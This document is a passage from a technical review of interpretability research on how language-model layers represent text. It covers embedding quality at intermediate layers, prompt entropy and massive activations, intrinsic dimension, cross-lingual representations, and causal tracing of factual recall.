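The 32 English tasks come from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten are classification tasks, such as identifying a bank customer's request from a short message. Nine compare the embeddings with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Six group texts by subject, four rank candidate texts by relevance, and three identify pairs of texts with the same meaning.

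Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from each layer on all 32 tasks and averaged the scores. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last layer. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reported a gain of at least 2% in each of three architectures.

The best of 24 layers will nearly always beat one fixed layer, even if the layers differ only by chance, so a 2% gain is weak evidence. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance, and the pattern also appears in bigger decoders. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, reran the 32 tasks and found that scores peaked at relative depths of .25 to .75, 10–20% above those in early or late layers. The two teams share two authors, so the replication is not fully independent.

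The scoring method may exaggerate the last layer's weakness. MTEB's classification tasks train a small classifier on the embeddings, but the other 22 tasks compare texts by the distance or angle between their vectors. The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel studied could distort these comparisons. They probably don't fully explain the weakness, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also trained linear classifiers at each layer on a set of science questions, and the classifiers' accuracy fell in late layers too.

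### Prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues propose that intermediate layers make good embeddings because they compress the text, keeping what matters and discarding noise. Their main measure of compression is prompt entropy, which describes how widely the token vectors of a single prompt spread out. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per token, and let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue gives the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, once it is divided by the sum of them all:

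$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The entropy is zero if every token vector lies along the same line. It reaches its maximum, $\log r$, if the vectors spread equally over $r$ directions.

In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as an information bottleneck, in which the model discards unneeded details. This interpretation fits their observations that the dip deepens during training, is more pronounced in larger Pythia models (from 14 million to 1 billion parameters), and deepens when the prompt contains many repeated tokens. *Does Representation Matter?* also reports a correlation of −.43 between entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B and performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

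However, the dip in entropy does not correspond to embedding quality across models. BERT's entropy stays high at every layer and Mamba's profile is fairly flat, yet intermediate layers produce better embeddings than the last layer in both. Skean and colleagues examined two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had adapted to produce better embeddings. One had higher prompt entropy than the original model and the other had lower, so good embeddings do not require this kind of compression.

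Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, has a similar dip. But Mamba is also trained autoregressively, so something else must contribute. One difference is that Pythia and AIM use attention, which Mamba lacks.

### One token behind the dip

In many decoders, most attention heads in the middle layers direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but attending to a token that contributes almost nothing has nearly the same effect. Massive activations also usually appear at the first token, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that these extreme values are enough to make prompt entropy collapse.

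Their argument is short. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the others. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total squared length that the vectors can have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first token alone supplies $\|x_0\|^2$, so $\lambda_1$ must be at least that large. The eigenvalues sum to the total squared length of all the vectors. Writing $c$ for the first token's squared length divided by that of all the others combined gives

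$$p_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \ \ge\ \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{\|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i \ge 1}\|x_i\|^2} = \frac{c}{c+1}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1 and a first token with a vector of length 100. Then $c$ is 10,000/100, or 100, and a single direction holds at least 99% of the total. The prompt entropy is at most about 2% of its maximum, even if the 100 ordinary vectors are at right angles to one another.

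This is close to what happens in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six decoders on 7,500 mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly grew, and the two changes had an average correlation of −.9. In the compressed layers of Pythia-410M, a slightly tighter version of the bound almost matched the measured entropy.

To remove the massive activation that caused the dip in Llama 3 8B, the experimenters deleted only what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads that used the first token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, and the dip disappeared only when the experimenters blocked every stage. In the models tested this way, the first token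 accounts for nearly all of the dip. The link with attention sinks is weaker, because in some cases the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

This also explains why Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy after each step inside a layer, found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Entropy dropped markedly only after the model added those outputs to the residual stream, where the giant vector persists.

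The dip is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the network first mixes information across the text through attention, then goes through a compression phase in its middle layers that benefits embeddings, and then refines the prediction. But their ablations measured entropy, attention and vector length, not embedding quality. Massive activations also point in almost the same direction whatever the input, so they can carry little information about what a particular text means.

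### Counting dimensions across texts

Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text. Other measures take one vector from each of thousands of texts and estimate how many dimensions the resulting cloud of points occupies. The participation ratio does this with the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, which give its variance along each of its main directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

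Like prompt entropy, the participation ratio is highly sensitive to one dominant direction. With eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 30, so the participation ratio is 10²/30, about 3.3. Four equal eigenvalues would give exactly 4. If the first eigenvalue were 4,000 instead of 4, the ratio would fall to about 1.003, although the other three eigenvalues would be unchanged.

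The participation ratio counts only straight directions, so it can exceed the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point locally. Points spread evenly around a circle have two equal covariance eigenvalues and therefore a participation ratio of 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone specifies each point.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) infers intrinsic dimension from distances alone. For each point $i$, it takes the distance $r_{i1}$ to the nearest other point and the distance $r_{i2}$ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i2}/r_{i1}$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points have roughly constant density nearby, the probability that the ratio exceeds some value $x$ is

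$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In ten dimensions, this happens for only about one point in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

If $\ln \mu_i$ averages 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. The estimate can be too high when the nearest neighbours differ mainly by noise. A later estimator, GRIDE, uses the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours instead, so researchers can check whether the estimate is stable as $k$ changes.

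### Expansion, contraction and meaning

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN to two families of transformers that do not process ordinary language. ESM-2 predicts masked amino acids in proteins, and iGPT predicts the next pixel of an image. The team averaged each layer's activations over the whole protein or image.

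In both the ESM-2 and iGPT families, the intrinsic dimension rose and then fell. In the largest ESM-2 model, it reached about 32 within the first third of the network, dropped to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. In the largest iGPT model, it also peaked at about 32, fell to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.4, and then formed a second, shallower peak.

To find which layers encode meaning, Valeriani and colleagues calculated the proportion of each item's nearest neighbours that shared its label. For proteins, the label identified distant relatives, which have similar structures but very different sequences. The proportion rose from almost zero at the input to about .8 on the plateau, then fell to .4 in the last layer. For images, where the label was the object in the picture, the proportion was highest near the minimum at .4. In both cases, neighbours shared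 labels most often at the end of the first peak, after the contraction. A preliminary test on Llama 2 70B gave a messier profile, with three peaks and two minima, but neighbours shared a sentence's sentiment most often at the first minimum.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five 32-layer decoders and associated meaning with the peak in intrinsic dimension. They used GRIDE to estimate this dimension from the last-token activations of 20-token passages, with 10,000 passages per sample. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. At its highest, the intrinsic dimension was in the tens, compared with 4,096 entries in each activation vector.

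The peak depends on coherent text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, the peak emerged only during training. From about the start of the peak onward, classifiers became less accurate at recovering sentence length. Their accuracy on tasks such as detecting swapped or out-of-place words levelled off within the peak, as did their accuracy at classifying sentiment and toxic comments. In OPT, the peak came later and so did the levelling-off, which makes it less likely that the association merely reflects layer number.

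Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. The rank correlation between the onset of the peak and average prediction error was .65 across 15 points, one for each pairing of five models with three collections of text. The 15 points therefore come from only five independent models.

Cheng and colleagues' result is compatible with Valeriani and colleagues' earlier one, although they present the two as contradictory. Suppose a text's sentiment determines one of 20 equally variable coordinates. A trained classifier can find that coordinate and ignore the rest, so it will succeed even while the dimension is high. The text's nearest neighbours will depend mostly on the other 19 coordinates. If those shrink in later layers, neighbours will increasingly share the same sentiment, although the layers have added no information about it. Cheng and colleagues used trained classifiers and Valeriani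 and colleagues used nearest neighbours, so the same process could have produced both results.

The two studies disagree about when the model comes to represent a text's meaning. It may do so at the peak in dimensionality, in which case the contraction only makes the result more prominent, or during the contraction, in which case the peak is preparation. Running both tests on the same models would help to decide, since the studies also differed in their data and in whether they averaged over tokens.

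The middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension (expansion) is also compatible with the dip in prompt entropy (compression), because the two measures compare different tokens. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of many texts, which excludes the first token and its very large activations. Prompt entropy compares all the tokens of one text, including the first.

### From good features to main computation

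A drop in embedding quality from the middle to the end of a profile is evidence about the late layers only. A 30-layer model could form good general-purpose features by layer 5, leave them unchanged until layer 25, and then overwrite some of them with information about the next token. Its middle layers would score higher than its last layer on MTEB even though they had computed nothing.

The rise from the early layers to the middle is more informative, because something must have made the features easier to use. The classifiers trained by Cheng and colleagues improved until some point within the peak, so the layers up to there contribute to general-purpose features. Accuracy on most tasks then stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the first half of the network plays a substantial role, but it does not show that the features stop improving because the main computation is over. The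 later layers may be computing something that sentiment and grammar tests cannot detect.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found direct evidence of such a division. On the same science questions, linear classifiers trained on the activations did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, while answers read out with the logit lens hardly improved until about halfway and then became more accurate up to the last layer. Part of this late rise could come from the logit lens failing at earlier layers. Either way, the layer where a new classifier does best doesn't reliably indicate the layer where the model can use its own answer.

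Image models offer a partial test of the specialisation account because their training objectives differ. Skean and colleagues tested five of them on object recognition. In ViT, which learns from labelled images, accuracy rose until the last layer, as expected when the test matches the training. In AIM, which predicts the next patch, it peaked at an intermediate layer. But accuracy also rose until the last layer in BEiT, which reconstructs masked patches much as BERT reconstructs masked words. BERT's best layers are intermediate, so the training objective cannot alone determine where general features are strongest.

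### Embedding models, base models and brain data

If a weak last layer results from next-token training, representations might change differently with depth in models trained to produce embeddings. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang and colleagues compared 25 embedding models with six base language models, using texts from 30 MTEB tasks. They did not score each layer on the tasks, so their results bear on the geometry of the profile but do not directly test the gain Skean and colleagues reported.

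One of their measures is the share of a text's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. In encoder-based embedding models, this share differed by only .015 between the first and last thirds of the layers. In the last third, it was .144 higher than in the first for decoder-based embedding models and .121 higher for base models. In decoder-based embedding models, the sharpest change of direction came at an average relative depth of .89, later than in base models. The type of architecture predicted these profiles better than whether the model had learned to produce embeddings. Decoder-based embedding models start out as ordinary language models, so they may inherit the profile. Either way, a turning point at mid-depth is not a general property of transformers.

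Training can also make the end of the network a good source of embeddings. Among the 25 embedding models, those whose main directions of variation differed most between the input and the last layer tended to score highest on MTEB, with an average rank correlation of .64 across tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether layers that barely change each text's neighbours are idle. In five models, they kept the first three and last three layers and removed 20% of the others. The median score fell by 9.9% when they removed layers that barely changed the neighbours, compared with 5.4% for layers chosen at random. Layers that barely change the arrangement of texts can therefore still contribute to a model's performance.

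Some brain recordings also support the importance of the middle layers. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used scans of three people listening to 20 hours of podcasts and trained linear maps from each layer's activations to brain activity. Intermediate layers gave the best predictions. In OPT-1.3B the best was layer 17 of 24, where next-token predictions read out with the tuned lens began to improve sharply. Across layers, brain prediction quality correlated with intrinsic dimension at .85 to .96 in all four models, but its correlation with the participation ratio was −.05 in Pythia-6.9B. Cheng and Antonello conclude that models first build abstract features, which resemble those in the brain, and then turn to prediction. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust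 but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. By contrast, they found that most pairs of layers in a multilingual BERT predicted most brain regions about equally well, and deeper layers did not systematically match higher-level regions. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 and did not follow the brain scores. Word vectors that ignore context predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT's last layer. Yang and colleagues gave the model only one sentence of context, about 15 words on average, compared with at least 256 tokens in the earlier study, which may have hidden some differences between layers. But if vectors with no context can predict brain activity this well, a high brain score is weak evidence that a layer performs the main computation.

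## The same meaning in different languages

Embedding scores show that a layer's activations are useful, but not whether they reflect a text's meaning or its wording. Translation separates the two because it keeps the meaning and changes the wording. An English question will lie closer to its Chinese translation than to other English questions if the layer arranges texts by meaning, but farther from it if the layer arranges them by wording. The separation is imperfect because names and numerals often stay the same in translation, and a question and its translation also have the same answer.

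### English words inside Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, a family of decoders whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. In the translation task, a prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" ("flower") for the model to translate. In the other two tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. For the Chinese tests, the team chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that the logit lens could give the probability of each version at every layer. The tuned lens would have been unsuitable because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is in Chinese, and so could turn an intermediate English prediction into Chinese.

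In the 80-layer model, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The logit lens's predictions there had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess over the 32,000-token vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, entropy fell to 1–2 bits and the English word was more probable. The Chinese word overtook it only in layers 71 to 80. The low probabilities in the first 40 layers may partly reflect the lens, which often fails in early layers.

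Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each activation vector $h$ bears on the next word at all. Their "token energy" compares $h$ with the unembedding vectors $u_t$ of all $v$ tokens, relative to how similar those vectors are to one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}.$$

Token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Even while the lens showed English words, most of the vector pointed in directions the lens cannot detect. Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They rejected the simple conclusion that the model translates into English and back.

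The English phase was also weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, with the Chinese version rising alongside the English one. In the other languages tested, English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that Chinese differed because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### Translations against unrelated sentences

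The logit lens follows only the coming word. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared whole sentences. Their hypothesis, named after a theory about the human brain, is that a model places inputs with the same meaning close together in one shared space, whatever their language or format. They used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and took the activations at the last token. To correct for anisotropy, they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. If $x_i$ is an English sentence and $y_i$ its translation, the score at layer $\ell$ is

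$$s_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_i \cos\big(h_\ell(x_i),h_\ell(y_i)\big) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j} \cos\big(h_\ell(x_i),h_\ell(y_j)\big).$$

The advantage for true translations was greatest in the middle layers. It appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose training data is mostly English, in Baichuan-2, whose main language is Chinese, and in BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages.

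The tokens closest to the middle-layer representations differed between these models. When Llama 3 read Chinese Wikipedia text, the logit lens showed its representations closer to the English translation of the next token from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. Baichuan-2's middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens when it read English. BLOOM had no clear dominant language, and its closest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations can therefore have similar representations even when those representations are not close to the vocabulary of any one language.

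### Where languages converge and diverge

Two studies from 2026 give more detailed profiles. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) compared English MMLU questions with versions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt and computed the cosine between the English average and the average for the other language.

In the 64-layer Qwen-3-32B, similarity to English from layer 6 to layer 55 was near .99 for Spanish and French, .95 to .97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under .9 for Hindi. The languages diverged slightly after layer 55, at a relative depth of .86. In the 30-layer Bloom-7.1B, similarity was .97 to .99 in the middle layers. It fell sharply between layers 24 and 30, to .36 for Arabic and .42 for Hindi.

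These plateaus are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study has no baseline of unrelated prompts. Averaging over all tokens also includes the massive activation that many decoders have at the first token. If, as in the earlier example, a prompt has a first vector of length 100 and 100 ordinary vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the ordinary vectors add up to a vector of length 10. Two prompts that share only the first vector would then have a cosine of 100²/(100² + 10²), or about .99. The location of the late divergence in Qwen-3-32B is better supported, because logit-lens predictions also shift from English towards the language of the prompt after layer 55.

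Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used the last token's activations and a better set of comparisons. They took logic puzzles and school mathematics problems in English and translated them into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. They then compared three kinds of pair in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct:

- the same question in English and another language
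- two different questions in English
- two different questions in the other language

Similarity between versions of the same question rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell at the end. Similarity between different questions in the same language fell in the middle layers and rose again near the output. Anisotropy alone cannot explain these opposite trends, because it would raise all three curves together. David Noel Ng made a related comparison of English and Chinese in work on repeating layers.

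Shao and colleagues divide the network into "conceptualization", "reasoning" and "textualization" layers. They also split the reasoning layers into active and idle ones, counting a layer as idle if its activations have a cosine similarity above .94 with those of the previous layer. Numbering layers from 0, they place the reasoning stage of the 32-layer Llama model at layers 2 to 29, with the idle part starting at layer 20 or 22, depending on the task. In the 28-layer Qwen model, reasoning runs from layer 3 to layer 25, and no layers are idle on three of the four tasks.

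The similarity curves do not justify such exact boundaries. For one set of logic puzzles in English and Chinese, the Llama model's similarity was .58 at layer 0, .75 at layer 2, .85 at layer 12, .81 at layer 23, .63 at layer 29 and .36 at layer 31. Shao and colleagues start the reasoning stage at layer 2 because the curve first switches from bending upwards to bending downwards there. But similarity was still rising at that layer, and the direction of bending changes more than a dozen times. Their idle layers also include most of the drop from .81 to .63. These layers were not idle, because they were separating the two languages, even though each changed the direction of the activations only a little.

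### Tuning only some of the layers

Both teams tested their divisions by training selected layers and leaving the others unchanged. Tamo and colleagues wanted to correct Qwen-3-32B's failure to follow English instructions to respond in the language of the question. On MMLU questions in other languages, the model chose the right answer 60.5% of the time but responded in the question's language only 8.4% of the time. Tuning only the last few layers, about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters, raised use of the correct language to 99.6% and accuracy to 74.4%. Tuning the whole model gave 99.9% and 78.8%.

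Tuning the late layers is therefore enough to change the output language, but the evidence that these layers are specially suited to it is weaker. Tuning randomly chosen layers raised use of the correct language almost as much, to 98.3%, but accuracy fell to 1.7%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this training had broken the model's ability to give usable answers. Tamo and colleagues also report that late-layer tuning did not change the similarity between languages in the middle layers. It could not have done so, because those layers were frozen and the prompts were the same.

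To improve reasoning, Shao and colleagues applied LoRA to one group of layers at a time. LoRA trains small additional matrices in place of the full weights. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after tuning. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction are sets of logic problems, and GSM8K contains school mathematics.

| Layers tuned | ProofWriter (%) | FOLIO (%) | LogicalDeduction (%) | GSM8K (%) |
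|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 55.4 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| First 2 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| "Active reasoning" (18–20 layers) | 57.7 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 67.9 |
| "Idle reasoning" (8–10 layers) | 48.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 65.2 |
| Last 2 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 45.3 | 56.5 |
| All 32 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 67.8 |

Tuning the active middle layers gave the best results on all three sets of logic problems. But this group has nine or ten times as many layers as the first or last group, and so far more trainable parameters. On mathematics, tuning just the first two layers worked best, which a difference in parameters cannot explain. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the middle layers were the best group to tune for every task, though tuning any group made the model worse at mathematics. These results show where training helps a particular model on a particular task, not where the model normally computes the answer.

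### The dispute over thinking in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya, words such as "the" and "and" seldom did. This suggests that these models do not compose a complete English sentence and then translate it.

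Part of the English advantage may come from the lens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda warns that a word's English token and its translations probably have similar unembedding vectors, which differ mainly in a component for the language. If English unembedding vectors are also slightly longer, English tokens will tend to rank higher. For example, if an activation vector gives a Chinese token a logit of 10, an English token with an unembedding vector at the same angle to the activation but 10% longer would get a logit of 11. The softmax would then make the English token about 2.7 times as probable as the Chinese one.

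Nanda reviewed experiments on Anthropic's Claude, including one that swaps English tokens in a Chinese prompt, and still thinks the model represents things in English by default. The reversal in Baichuan-2 is not conclusive, because Chinese tokens might have the longer vectors in a model trained mostly on Chinese.

Steering avoids this problem because it measures a change in the model's output. Schut and colleagues used sentences in each language to build steering vectors for topics such as animals. The vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Wu and colleagues found a smaller asymmetry when they steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment. Vectors made from the difference between its activations for "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well on Spanish and Chinese text as vectors made from Spanish or Chinese words.

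Both results show that activations derived from English can affect output in other languages. An advantage for English could mean that the shared space is centred on English, or that a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more precisely, which gives cleaner steering vectors. The evidence supports a shared representation that is often biased towards the main training language, but it does not support the claim that models translate internally into English.

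### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a model can handle a concept independently of its language. They gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, for example "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then replaced the last token's activations in the lemon prompt with those from the book prompt, at one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer:

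- Patching at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese.
- Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed it to "lemon" in Italian.
- Patching at later layers changed it to "book" in Italian.

At this position, the model therefore encodes the output language several layers before the concept. But the order depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

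The model may also identify the concept much earlier than the layer where it reaches the last token. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues left the last token unchanged and replaced the activations at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. The answer changed to "book" in Chinese as long as the replacement began by layer 15. After that layer, the last token no longer received information from the word. The change at around layer 16 in the first experiment therefore reflects attention moving the concept from the word's position to the last token.

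To test whether the concept itself is tied to a language, the team averaged the activations for the same word over five prompts with different input and output languages. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a part $z_{L_i}$ for the input language. The average of $k$ vectors is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C+z_{L_i}) = z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{L_i},$$

which keeps the concept part intact and blurs the language part. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a confused mixture that the model translates badly. Instead, patching in the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching in activations from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. The benefit of averaging across languages also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual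 Aya 23 8B.

This is stronger evidence for shared content than similarity alone, because the model can use the averaged vector to produce a translation. The experiment does not show whether the shared part is neutral or leans towards English. None of the five input languages was English, but if the model gave every language's word for "book" an English-like representation, averaging would preserve that resemblance. The experiment also covers only simple words with close equivalents in every language.

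### Shared content and reasoning

The middle layers of these models represent much of a text's content in a form that depends little on its language. This does not show that they reason about the content, because similarity between translations cannot be used to detect reasoning. If a model solved a logic puzzle step by step in its middle layers, it would probably take the same steps for the English and Chinese versions, so their activations would stay equally close throughout. They would also stay equally close if the middle layers merely carried the puzzle forward without solving any of it.

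Comparing different questions that have the same answer comes closer to a test of reasoning. Wu and colleagues did this with arithmetic and found that expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", had more similar representations than expressions with different values. The layers might have computed the shared answer, or the similarity might reflect the size of the numbers in the question. The second number in each expression had only one digit, so the first numbers in two sums with the same total differed by at most 8, while sums with different totals could contain numbers of very different sizes. Telling these explanations apart would require changing an intermediate result inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match.

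## Changing activations in fact recall and calendar arithmetic

Fact recall and calendar arithmetic suit experiments that change activations because each question has a short answer and the experimenter knows what information the model needs. In a decoder's earlier layers, changing activations at the question's words usually affects the answer, while in later layers changing them at the last token does. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) interprets this as a switch from processing the context to forming the prediction, about two-thirds of the way through the network. But attention has to move information from the question's words to the last token before the model can answer, so the pattern could mark when the information moves, without any change in the kind of computation.

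### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which activations a model needs in order to recall a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the 48-layer GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times:

- In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally and they saved every activation.
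- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
- In the restored run, they added the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the remaining layers run.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of the vector at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the probability that restoring it recovers:

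$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector helped most at two sites, the last token of the subject and the late layers at the prompt's last token. The late site is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position. At the early site, restoring one vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect there, recovering up to 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, while attention mattered more at the late site.

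Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLP blocks contribute to the recall by restoring a vector at the subject's last token while freezing the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer still did. So the MLP blocks in between must add something the model needs. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks look up stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the prompt's last token.

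The peak at layer 15, a relative depth of only about .3, appears only at the subject's last token. At the prompt's last token, the strongest effects come near the end of the network. Even for a single fact, the profile depends on which token's activations the experimenter restores.

### How the fact reaches the last token

Causal tracing shows where information is present but not when it moves. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested when it moves by blocking attention. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple), they stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. Because information can still pass through neighbouring layers, they blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

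Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut the probability by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

The subject's vector gains a lot of related content before its information moves. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the subject's last token and, after removing common words, counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the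 same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

In the next step, attention selects the answer from many related words in the subject's vector. In 68% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention block's addition to the last token. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector at the same layer, so attention did more than copy the vector. Some heads also hold facts in their weights, since in 30% of these cases a head's weights alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. MLP blocks also added the answer directly, but in only 31% of prompts.

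An early lookup at the subject may be common across decoders, but the type of block that performs it varies. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLP blocks to recall at the subject's last token.

### Why tracing did not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit a fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a lookup table from keys to values. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat W$ such that $\hat W k_* = v_*$, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

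If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at several layers and measured success with a rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

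The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13).

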